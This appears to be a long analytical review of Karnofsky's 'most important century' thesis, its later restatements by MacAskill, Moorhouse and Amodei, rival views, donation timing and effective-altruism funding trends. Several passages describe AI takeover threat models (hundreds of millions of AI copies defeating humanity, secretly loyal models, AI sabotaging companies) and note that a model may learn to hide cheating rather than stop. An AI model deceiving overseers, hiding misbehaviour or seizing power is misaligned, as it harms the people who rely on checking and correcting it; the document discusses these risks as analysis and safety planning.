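MacAskill suggests several earlier candidates for the most important time in history, including the period when today's major religions formed, the writing of the American constitution, the Second World War and the Cold War. John Adams, the second American president, thought his country's institutions would last for thousands of years and so had to begin well.

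The twentieth century is a particularly strong candidate for the most important century. Its wars helped decide which countries would have the wealth and technology to build AI, and a large enough nuclear war might have prevented anyone from building it. If the first countries to develop powerful AI can permanently shape the future, the events that put them ahead may have mattered more than anything they do with it.

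Karnofsky's answer, that the effects of earlier actions were too chaotic to foresee, is more convincing for 1700 than for 1950. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, two pioneers of computing, had already discussed the possible dangers of intelligent machines. A donor who took them seriously could have founded the field of AI safety when almost nobody worked on it. But the donor would have had no modern AI systems to study and couldn't have known that neural networks would succeed. So the twentieth century may rank higher by how much depended on it than by how much a well-meaning person could knowingly have changed. MacAskill would give that person's ignorance a lot of weight.

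### Whether "most important" is too vague

This comparison is hard to settle partly because Karnofsky never defines a measure of importance. Critics object that without one, nobody can compare two centuries or show that he is wrong. *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* (Karnofsky 2021) gives the phrase's first meaning as the most important century for humanity "due to" humans ceasing to be the main force in world events, which mixes the definition with a reason for thinking that our century satisfies it.

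The criticism is right about the title, but not about every claim made under it. If humans still run the world in 2100 and no AI system or digital person has taken over, the first meaning's central event will not have happened. The ranking, however, remains vague. Suppose AI changes the world this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and nine later revolutions are just as big. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the most important, this century's chance falls to one in ten, though people today would still have good reason to prepare for AI. Karnofsky replied to a similar point in the comments on his burden-of-proof essay, saying that AI might speed up history so much that this century contains as many major events as many ordinary centuries combined. His wish for a "wake-up call" is a reason to use the superlative, but not evidence that it is true.

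### Long chains of plausible steps

A different worry concerns how people judge an argument with many links. Philip Trammell, an economist who also studies when philanthropists should spend their money, describes how believers can become too confident in one. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and at each step a tenth of the remaining readers find a reason to stop. The share who accept the conclusion is

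0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 35%

Almost two-thirds of readers reject the argument, even though 90% of those who consider any given step accept it. Each sceptic's objection therefore looks weak to almost everyone who knows the reply. Even if believers have heard and answered every objection, they can still be wrong to ignore that most readers disagree.

Something similar may be happening with Karnofsky's argument. Some critics doubt explosive growth, while others doubt lock-in or digital people, and a reply to one doubt doesn't answer the others. Vivid detail can make a long story more convincing, even though each added requirement makes it less probable.

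Still, Karnofsky's estimates come down to one in six because he multiplies some of his main uncertainties. Some links also have alternatives, since misaligned AI could replace humans as the main force in the world even if nobody builds a digital person. Disagreement is better evidence when the sceptics have studied the steps they reject. Trammell's point is a good reason to lower one's confidence in the whole chain, but it can't be used to identify which link is weak.

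### MacAskill's later view

MacAskill has since moved much closer to Karnofsky's view. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced its 2025 interview with him by saying that he now believes we are entering one of the most critical periods ever. It titled part of the interview "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history".

MacAskill's own writing supports this. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) see a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade, and think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. MacAskill's estimate that this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value is also hard to reconcile with a 0.1% to 1% chance that this is the most influential century.

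It isn't a strict contradiction, because an event can settle a great deal even if a donor has little influence over it. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that people can do useful things now and can't always leave the problems to future AI systems. In 2020, MacAskill's main reason for waiting was that wiser successors would use the money better. If some of the important decisions will be made before those successors can act, their greater wisdom is no longer a good enough reason to wait.

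## How the argument has been restated since large language models

Others besides MacAskill have gone from thinking in centuries to thinking in years. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls an early summary of the hypotheses he and his colleagues were investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Karnofsky's 2021 essays concentrated on "fast" and "big", and their argument only required "soon" to mean before 2100. Since chatbots made AI familiar in late 2022, he and others have put much more weight on "soon" and "bad".

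### Karnofsky on takeover and luck

The 2021 essays raised the possibility that AI systems might defeat humanity, but hardly explained how. Karnofsky tried to fill that gap in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He didn't assume that the AI would be far cleverer than people. His argument was about numbers, because the computers that train a system can afterwards run copies of it. Suppose training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations, and a copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second to work at human speed. A year of work then takes about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, so the computing power used for training could instead provide

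10<sup>30</sup> / (3 × 10<sup>21</sup>) ≈ 300 million years of work

Karnofsky's own estimate was several hundred million copies running for a year. That many workers could earn money, find human allies and develop weapons. A later post on Cold Takes adds the condition that someone or something would have to aim them at defeating humanity. He is less sure whether AI systems would ever want this.

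He also began "nearcasting", which means asking what would happen if transformative AI arrived in a world much like today's. The 2021 essays discussed galaxies and billions of years, while he used nearcasting to consider what a particular AI company should do with a dangerous model.

In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky described how things might go well even if people handled AI badly. The title is a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity", which held that humanity was probably doomed but should put up a good fight. In Karnofsky's scenario, AI is at first roughly as capable as people, and simple precautions are enough to get useful work out of it even if its goals aren't quite what its makers wanted. People then use it to prepare for far more capable AI.

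The first stage might not need to last long. A million AI researchers working at ten times human speed for four months would do about 3.3 million years of work. They could study how to control stronger systems, or find ways for rival countries to check each other's compliance with an agreement. But this depends on people using those months for safety rather than for building the stronger systems sooner.

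### Karnofsky at Anthropic

After leaving Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, according to Cold Takes' *About (+highlights)*. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is married to its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario is its chief executive.

Karnofsky gave the fullest recent statement of his views in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The interviewer put the family's stake in the company at tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern about bias "totally legitimate" and said people shouldn't simply trust him.

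He now describes AI as potentially the second advanced species ever, after humans. He argues that humans run the world because they invent things. In a conflict with AI, humans would start with most of the resources and the advantage of defending. Better technology could overcome both advantages, so automated research worries him most.

He pays particular attention to AI that can do AI research, because it could make every other danger arrive sooner and is easier to track than most abilities. To learn whether AI could design better robots, somebody would have to spend a lot of time and money helping it succeed. AI companies already make that effort for AI research when they try to automate their own work.

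If AI matched human researchers at AI research, Karnofsky sees a 50% chance that the following six to 12 months would bring several years' worth of AI progress. He imagines a company that suddenly gains a million fast-working clones of its few dozen best researchers, but no more chips. Some people expect this to change little, because the clones would need chips for experiments. He replies that companies already compete fiercely for such researchers, and that this company would reorganise its work around whatever needed the fewest chips. His view of how much automated research would speed up progress is more cautious than the 2021 essays might suggest, though it covers only progress in AI, not in science as a whole.

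He has also become more worried about people using AI to seize power. He thinks an AI takeover is probably more likely, but that the two risks may be similarly important. A head of state could take over the world and make digital copies of himself to supervise everyone forever. This is the earlier lock-in argument, but it specifies who would take control. Or someone at an AI company could make its models secretly loyal to them, and governments might then put those models in charge of their armies.

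Asked to rate how well humanity was handling all this on a scale of zero to ten, he answered "pretty close to a 0". He still said we would "probably" get a happy ending, though 80,000 Hours summarises his odds as roughly even. He compares the situation to Covid, where he thinks most of the policy response was poor but scientists produced vaccines quickly.

Karnofsky's optimism comes partly from how AI has developed. Older accounts predicted that AI would go from the level of a foolish person to that of Einstein almost at once. He thought AI had passed the lower level by 2023. When he wrote, researchers had since had more than two years to study systems that were capable but not yet overwhelming, and they have now had more than three and a half. This is good evidence against a sudden jump, but the period for studying such systems may be ending in some fields, such as mathematics.

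In 2026 Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle the risks of more capable models. The new version drops the earlier versions' implied promise that Anthropic would pause on its own if it couldn't keep the risks low. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky explains that a company can spend a long time in a "grey zone", unable to show either that its AI is safe or that it is dangerous. Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that one kind of risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks that if one company paused in that situation, other companies would see the pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

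GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since the admission could force the company to stop. Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treating it as a matter of trust because Anthropic gave up a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Karnofsky's argument about the grey zone seems sound, but it favours the company in which his family has a large stake, so people without such a stake should check it. Karnofsky himself says that companies can't keep the risk low without regulation.

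### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the best-developed case for the shorter horizon. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort would grow 25-fold a year on current trends, because companies' computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year and running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper. If AI did 1% as much research as people this year, it would do 25% as much next year and about six times as much as people the year after.

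Jones's equation for ideas gives a sense of how much research a century of progress in a decade would take. Over a normal century, 4% growth would multiply research effort by about 50. To make the same progress ten times as fast, effort has to be higher at every stage:

- If λ is 1, so that doubling the researchers doubles the speed of progress, it must start at ten times today's level and end at about 500 times.
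- If λ is 0.5, it must start at 100 times and end at about 5,000 times.

Even if AI research effort grew only fivefold a year, it would go from matching human effort to 5,000 times as much in a little over five years. This is partly why MacAskill and Moorhouse think their conclusion holds without AI improving its own software, and even if companies soon stop adding computing power. But the calculation covers only thinking, and they accept that progress would be slower where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. Some fields would therefore make a century's worth of progress sooner than others.

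"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the danger of technology outpacing human decisions by imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. In that decade, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier. If technology sped up this much but people did not, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

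MacAskill and Moorhouse are concerned with a series of decisions that would be hard to reverse. AI takeover is one danger, but others would remain even if AI did what its makers wanted. Someone who controlled it could become a dictator, or new weapons could spread. Governments would also have to decide what rights digital beings should have and who owns the resources of space. Superintelligent AI might help with some of these decisions, but it could arrive too late for others. For example, rivals may be more willing to share power before any of them has won it.

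### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei's first long essay on the subject, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), was about the benefits of AI. He suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, and he expected gains in mental health and economic development too. He thought intelligence alone couldn't remove every limit on the pace of progress, since experiments take time and people can refuse to adopt new technology. His speed-up was therefore roughly tenfold, far below the most extreme examples in Karnofsky's essays.

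In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei turns to the risks. He defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing in one country in about 2027. At ten times human speed, they would do 500 million person-years of work every year.

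He asks what a national security adviser should fear from that country:

1. It might have hostile goals of its own.
2. It might help terrorists cause far more destruction.
3. A dictator or a company might use it to dominate the world.
4. It might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, even if it was peaceful.
5. The changes it brought might be too fast for society to absorb.

The argument still relies on AI that builds better AI. Amodei says AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and might build its successor without human help within one or two years. He thinks AI systems could turn against people, but rejects the claim that training must make them seek power. He thinks models pick up many humanlike personalities from their training text and don't pursue one goal at any cost. He thinks the odds are good if people act carefully.

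Agreement among these versions is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. Karnofsky and Amodei are brothers-in-law who work at the same company, and Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to join them. They may see evidence that outsiders can't, but they also have strong incentives to believe that their company's product will change the world.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the strongest rival account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be important. They expect AI's effects to take decades, and they expect people to stay in control.

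Their main point is that better AI models are only the first step. Developers then have to turn the models into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change the way they work. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill, adoption is slower still. Epic, a health software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, but outside researchers found that it missed about two-thirds of cases. Test scores can also mislead, since a model that passes a bar exam may not be able to do a lawyer's work.

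Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence automatically brings greater power. People already use machines to do things they couldn't do alone, and they can use AI the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't greatly outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Karnofsky partly agrees. He told 80,000 Hours that political campaigns spend huge sums on persuasion and change very few votes, so a million more experts might not achieve much.

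Karnofsky thinks research is different, because a million more scientists would discover a lot. One objection is that the number of researchers has grown enormously over 50 years without speeding up progress. He accepts that discoveries get harder as a field matures, but expects AI to add researchers much faster than discoveries get harder.

A better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI research depends very little on the slow adoption they describe. A company can use a new model in its own laboratory as soon as it works, without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it. Amodei reports that some of the best engineers he knows already leave almost all their coding to AI. If that work leads to much more capable AI, the company could have a dangerous model while most offices were still learning to use the previous one.

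The evidence so far partly fits both accounts. AI has made remarkable progress in mathematics and programming, yet its effect on national productivity still appears small. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such a gap. The gap is good evidence against an imminent economy-wide boom, but weak evidence about what could happen inside a few companies.

### What the shorter horizon changes

| Link | Karnofsky, 2021 | Karnofsky since 2025 | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Amodei |
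|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange future | a civilization across the galaxy | a second advanced species | digital beings, claims on space | a "country of geniuses" |
| Speed | up to 100,000 years of progress in one | even odds of an explosion in AI progress | a century in a decade | 50–100 years of biology in 5–10 |
| Arrival | about two in three by 2100 | key thresholds possible by early 2028 | serious chance within a decade | possibly one to two years |
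| Permanence | values fixed for billions of years | a ruler nobody can remove | several decisions that are hard to reverse | one power dominating the world |
| Influence | real, if we knew what would help | many small ways to reduce risk | some steps work only in advance | good odds if people act |

Recent versions of the argument mostly leave out the prospect of humanity settling the galaxy. Someone who thinks AI could escape human control by 2030 can want to prevent that without knowing whether aliens exist or how long economic growth can last.

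The newer versions also require much less automation. People could still do almost 10% of the original work if progress sped up tenfold, but no more than 0.01% if it sped up 10,000-fold. Bottlenecks are therefore a weaker objection to a century of progress in a decade than to the most dramatic examples from 2021.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument also avoids the objection from priors, unless someone adds that the results will last for billions of years. It needs AI to do a large share of research soon, which people can judge by watching what AI does. It doesn't need this decade to be the most important ever. That claim would be harder to defend than the earlier one about the century, since a prior of 1 in 1,000 for a century averages only 1 in 10,000 for each decade in it.

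Institutions matter more on the shorter timescale. If technology advanced at ten times the usual pace, a law that took two years to pass would come after 20 years' worth of change. A government that expected the same change by 2090 could wait for better evidence and correct its mistakes.

The shorter horizon also makes the argument easier to test. If AI still did little research by 2036, that would count heavily against Amodei and against MacAskill and Moorhouse, but much less against what Karnofsky wrote in 2021.

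## What to do if the argument is right

Karnofsky finished his 2021 essays without telling readers how to make the century go well. He couldn't say whether many of the things they could do, such as starting an AI company or campaigning for more safeguards, would help or do harm. Much depended on which of two views of the danger was right.

### Caution and competition

In the "caution" picture, the worst outcomes come from building PASTA too quickly. Karnofsky ranked four ways the change might go, from worst to best:

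1. AI systems with goals of their own spread through space and push humans aside.
2. Countries keep control of their AI but race each other to expand, and perhaps go to war. One person could end up ruling much of the galaxy permanently.
3. Countries negotiate beforehand, for example about how many digital people each may create.
4. Countries cooperate well enough to put off every irreversible step while people decide what future they want. Toby Ord calls this the "Long Reflection".

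In the "competition" picture, who develops PASTA first matters most, because that government or company would make the crucial decisions about everything that followed. The two pictures lead to conflicting advice.

| | Caution | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | discourage investment and slow down | help the best country or company go faster |
| Secrecy | hold back results that would speed everyone up, but share safety work | keep anything useful from rivals |
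| Rivalry | build trust between the major powers | accept hostile relations to stay ahead |

Some people combine them. They want one country to hurry now so that it has a long enough lead to be careful later.

An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that if everyone goes slowly, there is a 10% chance of misaligned AI, and otherwise two countries are equally likely to win. If the country we prefer rushes, the chance of misaligned AI rises to 20%, but its chance of winning otherwise rises to 70%. Count its victory as 1, misaligned AI as 0 and its rival's victory as *v*. The expected values are

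slow: 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*) = 0.45 + 0.45*v*

fast: 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3*v*) = 0.56 + 0.24*v*

Rushing is better only if *v* is below about 0.52, meaning that a rival's victory would be about half as good as our own or worse. If rushing raised the risk of misaligned AI to 40%, it would be the wrong choice for any *v*.

So it matters a great deal how hard it is to build AI that does what people want, and experts disagreed widely about this. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents saw less than a 5% chance that AI failing to do what people want would drastically reduce the value of the future, while others saw more than a 95% chance.

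He took both views seriously but worried that people would favour competition for bad reasons. Beating the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding a shared mistake, and it often pays better. He also expected people to be too sure about who the good guys were.

His later views mix the two. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he thinks many AI companies don't believe in the risks or don't care, and he rejected the idea that they all wish they could slow down and race only because the others do. He expects that if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the overall effect would be bad. He also hopes the United States keeps its lead, partly because a country that is well ahead might find it easier to negotiate an end to the race.

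That conclusion is convenient for someone who works at a leading American AI company, and nobody has tested the claim that progress would slow only slightly. The argument is also more convincing for one company than for all of them. Karnofsky agrees that if each leading company were going ahead only because of the others, they should be able to solve the problem together.

### A call to vigilance

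In 2021 Karnofsky named four kinds of work that seemed good in either picture: technical research on making AI safe, research on the open strategic questions, helping governments and societies become kinder and more thoughtful, and spreading these ideas. He thought even a trillion dollars sent to the right place wouldn't solve the problem, because too few people had worked out what to do.

In *Call to Vigilance*, the last essay of the series, Karnofsky asked readers not to rush to "do something" and then move on. He advised them to do whatever was clearly helpful and otherwise prepare to act later, by learning about AI and policy, moving towards a relevant career and meeting others with the same interests. He also asked them to fill in a form about their skills so that he could find them when a suitable job came up.

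This was reasonable advice if better opportunities were coming and there was time to wait for them. Karnofsky didn't find it satisfying, and later called the question of what to do "the lamest part" of the series.

### How the advice became concrete

In early 2023 Karnofsky published several more practical essays. *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, on his blog Cold Takes, starts with a way that talking about AI could do harm. Someone tries to persuade a friend that AI will be powerful and that building it too fast is dangerous. The friend grasps only the first point, which is easier to understand, and sets out to help the right people build it first. Karnofsky says he had seen something like this happen several times, in cases that mattered.

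He had worried about this while writing the 2021 series. He chose the word "century" partly because it would be less exciting to the people he most feared would join a race. He also accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them out. In 2023 he advised explaining in detail how AI could turn against the people who build it, since that gives them a reason not to hurry. He had listed spreading these ideas as clearly helpful, but the effect depends a lot on which ideas people remember.

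In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky recommended work in safety research, government, forecasting and information security. He thought it plausible that one more good person would help as much in security as in safety research, because a thief who stole a careful company's AI could use it carelessly. He also told readers to "jog, don't sprint", because people who sacrifice everything when the stakes are so high may burn out or make worse decisions.

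The advice for companies is harder to follow. Karnofsky's *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*, published on Cold Takes, tells them to avoid hype and put out fewer flashy demonstrations, but also to stay at the forefront of AI. It advises them to prepare for decisions that would cost them money by choosing investors who would accept this and adopting a legal structure that lets leaders put humanity ahead of shareholders. It also tells them to discuss in advance what would make them stop training more powerful models. *How major governments can help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023) mostly advises governments to be cautious.

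In January 2024, Karnofsky's *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* listed openings at the UK's AI Safety Institute, METR and several AI companies. Many of the jobs involved testing AI for dangerous abilities. He hoped that such tests would become routine, that developers would have to add safeguards or stop if the results were bad, and that countries would eventually enforce this together.

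By the time of the 2025 interview, his list had grown to 39 projects. They included:

- deliberately training AI models to deceive people, in order to study how to detect and prevent it
- protecting AI companies against sabotage, including by their own AI systems
- deciding when a model should obey its user and when it should refuse
- finding out what AI models seem to prefer, in case their welfare matters
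- tracking how many people form intense relationships with AI
- stockpiling masks and other protection against pandemics

Karnofsky's main point was that people could now tell whether their work had succeeded. In 2016, safety researchers mostly had to theorise, because no AI was capable enough to be worth studying. Now they could try to make a model cheat less and measure the result.

This is progress, but a project can meet its goal and still do no good. Karnofsky notes that a model that appears to cheat less may only have learned to hide its cheating. One company's success may also achieve little unless others succeed too. If three of ten similar companies make their AI impossible to steal, a thief can steal from one of the other seven. Protection against sabotage helps even if only some companies achieve it, because three companies with trustworthy AI are much better than none.

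Other lists include similar items. Todd's *What would actually reduce AI risk* adds preparing for the governance of space and keeping any one country or company from dominating the future. Its last item is to improve the list, since nobody can be confident that they are doing the best thing.

### Giving now or investing

Donors can also wait. If a fund grows by 5% a year after inflation, after 50 years it will have grown by a factor of

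1.05<sup>50</sup> ≈ 11.5

Spending now is justified only if a dollar spent today does at least 11.5 times as much good as a dollar spent in 50 years. MacAskill uses a wait of 200 years, which multiplies the fund by about 17,000. He adds that later donors may choose better. Suppose we have a 60% chance of spending money well, later donors have an 80% chance, and money spent badly achieves nothing. The threshold for a 50-year wait then rises from 11.5 to about 15.

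But the money might come too late, after AI has settled the important questions or killed everyone. The table shows how much more good a dollar must do today than later to justify spending it now.

| Wait | Yearly return | If the money will still be useful | If there is a 50% chance it comes too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 5% | 11.5 times | 5.7 times |
| 5 years | 5% | 1.3 times | 0.6 times |
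| 5 years | 30% | 3.7 times | 1.9 times |

In the middle row, a donor who fears being too late should give now even if a dollar does only two-thirds as much good today as it would later. The bottom row shows why some donors want to buy shares in AI companies and wait. But if the money goes to a company that is raising funds, it also pays for the progress the donor is worried about. In 2023, when Karnofsky saw few obvious places to donate, he similarly suggested setting aside money in investments that would grow if AI advanced. By 2025 he thought the case for donating had become stronger.

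*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who divides money between safety research and gaining influence over AI development. It assumes that extra spending brings diminishing returns and that the chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The best rate of spending was usually between 5% and 35% of the fund each year. Funders at the time were spending at most 3%.

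The best spending rate depended on how soon artificial general intelligence was likely to arrive. If making it safe was hard and the median date was 2030, the funder should spend about 35% a year. If safety was just as hard but the median date was 2050, the funder should spend only about 5% a year, because it was better to save up enough to make a real difference. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model and recommends only about 3% a year once the median date is within a few decades. Neither model can settle the question, since both depend on guesses about how much good the money does.

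Saving has ordinary risks too. Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation as one of the major funders. The cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published.

In 2026 the debate was about whether to wait a few years, rather than centuries, before giving. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that MacAskill thought a large donor might give away about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. She and her colleagues preferred 30–50%. MacAskill still favoured waiting, but now because an intelligence explosion might be near and AI investments could grow enormously before it.

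Carol N replies that people who will become rich from AI already own AI investments, so philanthropic funding will grow even faster than those investments do. A dollar given later would then be one of many. The version on Manifund, a charitable funding platform, adds that donors learn by giving, and that some opportunities, such as elections, have fixed dates. *We need unhobbled donors* points out that new organisations need years to earn policymakers' trust, and money given in 2029 can't speed that up. These seem good reasons to fund slow work now, but they don't show that every project deserves money early.

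### Whether trying to help has helped

A particular person may be unable to affect a century, however important it is. MacAskill gives the example of a farmer in the Central African Republic, who lacks the opportunities open to a rich donor. People who do have influence may not know which actions would help.

The clearest example is how fast to develop transformative AI. Karnofsky thinks the world would be better off if it took longer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. It considers only people who already exist, all of whom will eventually die without a great medical advance. Delay would do them great harm, but a decade's delay would matter little to someone who cares mainly about the next billion years.

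Critics argue that efforts to make AI safer have already backfired. Warnings about AI's power may have encouraged investment more than caution. Safety research can make AI more reliable and so easier to sell. People who join a company to make it more careful also help it compete. Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky on his podcast whether he regretted Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

Karnofsky answers the charge that warnings about AI have sped up its development by imagining a world without them. That world might have more time before dangerous AI arrived, but almost nobody would be preparing for it, and he thinks that would be worse. This is plausible, though no one can check it. His comparison also treats the warnings as a group, when some may have helped and others may have done harm.

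In 2025 Karnofsky was very unsure about his own work. An interviewer asked whether a project's odds of helping rather than harming the long-run future were more like 60/40 or 51/49, and he thought they were even closer to 50/50 than that. Safety research might draw people away from a better approach, give them false confidence, or help a dictator control AI.

If success would do as much good as failure would do harm, a 51% chance of helping is worth 0.51 − 0.49, or 2% of the value of certain success. A 60% chance is worth 20%, ten times as much. Learning which actions would help can therefore be worth far more than putting in more effort. The risk of doing harm also strengthens the case for waiting, if waiting really brings knowledge. When mistakes do harm instead of just wasting money, MacAskill's improvement from 60% to 80% triples the value of a dollar, and the threshold for a 50-year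 wait rises to about 34.

The interviewer objected that doubling all the work on AI safety would surely be more than 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed, because many people's errors partly cancel out. If 10,000 projects of equal size each had an independent 51% chance of helping, the chance that more of them helped than harmed would be about 98%. But people who work on AI safety read the same essays and often take money from the same funders. If they are wrong about something basic, such as whether careful people should build powerful AI themselves, adding more of them would make the mistake bigger.

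## What the essays changed in effective altruism

Many people who act on Karnofsky's argument belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Its best-known organisations include GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours.

### Priorities before 2021

Before the essays, global health got the most money. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimates that the movement spent $416 million in 2019. About $185 million of this went to global health, $55 million to farm animals, $41 million to preventing pandemics and $40 million to risks from AI. These figures are very rough. About $260 million of the total came from Open Philanthropy.

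About 18% of the movement's most engaged members worked on AI and 6% on global poverty, after adjusting for those who named several causes. Leaders surveyed at a 2020 meeting would ideally have raised AI's share of the movement's money and labour from about 13% to 28%, and cut global poverty's share from 30% to 9%.

Effective altruism's leaders already wanted to more than double AI's share a year before Karnofsky published. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and Open Philanthropy had funded AI safety since 2015, according to its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*.

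Karnofsky had changed his own priorities by then too. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he described moving his focus from bed nets to farm animals to digital people by repeatedly asking whether he could help more. He called the result "avant-garde effective altruism" and compared it to jazz that lifelong fans love and newcomers hear as noise.

### Where the money went

In 2021, the year of the essays, Open Philanthropy announced that it planned to give $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations that year, up from $100 million the year before, and perhaps $500 million in each of the next two years, as quoted in *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants* (2023). The later increases didn't happen, partly because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy committed $300 million over three years instead, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating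 $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025).

AI funding grew little at first. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2023 at about $46 million, not much above the 2019 estimate of the whole movement's AI funding. Figures for a single year can mislead, because one grant may pay for five years of work.

The large increase in AI safety funding came later. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

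Global health funding also grew. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports more than $400 million in grants that year to help people and farm animals. In mid-2026 Coefficient Giving raised its near-term commitment to GiveWell's grants to $1 billion, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

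The table gives figures for the whole movement in 2019 and for Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving, after that.

| Year | Risks from AI | Global health |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $40 million | $185 million |
| 2021 | – | $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations |
| 2023 | $46 million (outside count) | $300 million committed over three years |
| 2024 | $168 million (funder's own count) | $87 million to GiveWell's recommended charities |
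| 2025 | $351 million | over $400 million, including farm animals |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | $1 billion near-term commitment to GiveWell |

The rows don't form a consistent series. For 2024, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, while the funder's own figure is $168 million. Some of the apparent jump after 2023 therefore comes from a change in who did the counting. But the funder's own figures doubled in 2025 and will probably almost triple in 2026, so most of the growth is real.

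Outsiders have had trouble tracking the movement's funding. The first version of *Historical EA funding data* (2025) concluded that the movement's grants had been falling steadily since 2022. Its author withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied figures for unpublished grants and for funders it had left out.

Coefficient Giving attributes the recent increase in its AI spending to rapid progress in AI, the rise of AI agents that write code, the revenue of AI companies and its staff's own use of the technology. It also expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them. If the essays had persuaded it to spend more on AI, we might expect an earlier jump, in 2022 or 2023. The essays could still have had a delayed effect, for example if readers went on to start organisations that now receive grants.

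### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

Bowerman (2025) announced on 20 March in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that 80,000 Hours would put its new effort into helping the world get safely through the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The organisation kept its older advice online, and its job board still lists other work, though with a higher bar for including it. But 80,000 Hours (2025) said in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that readers should expect no new articles on unrelated subjects for the foreseeable future.

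80,000 Hours based the decision on the recent speed of AI progress and the growing resources going into AI. It originally said that such AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. In early 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade" because it now considers 2030 to 2035 more likely than before 2030. Both timelines are far shorter than Karnofsky's, which gave even odds of transformative AI by 2060, so the shift depended on evidence that wasn't in his essays.

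The organisation admitted that other causes would become more neglected as a result and called the new strategy a bet that might not pay off. *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* criticises it for making the change without warning or public consultation. Some members also worried that the change would bring fewer people into the movement, which matters to charities that will never work on AI.

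### What members think

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, regularly asks members of the movement how much priority each cause should get. In 2019, the 1,687 people who chose at least one top cause chose global poverty most often, followed by climate change and then AI, according to *EA Survey 2019 Series*.

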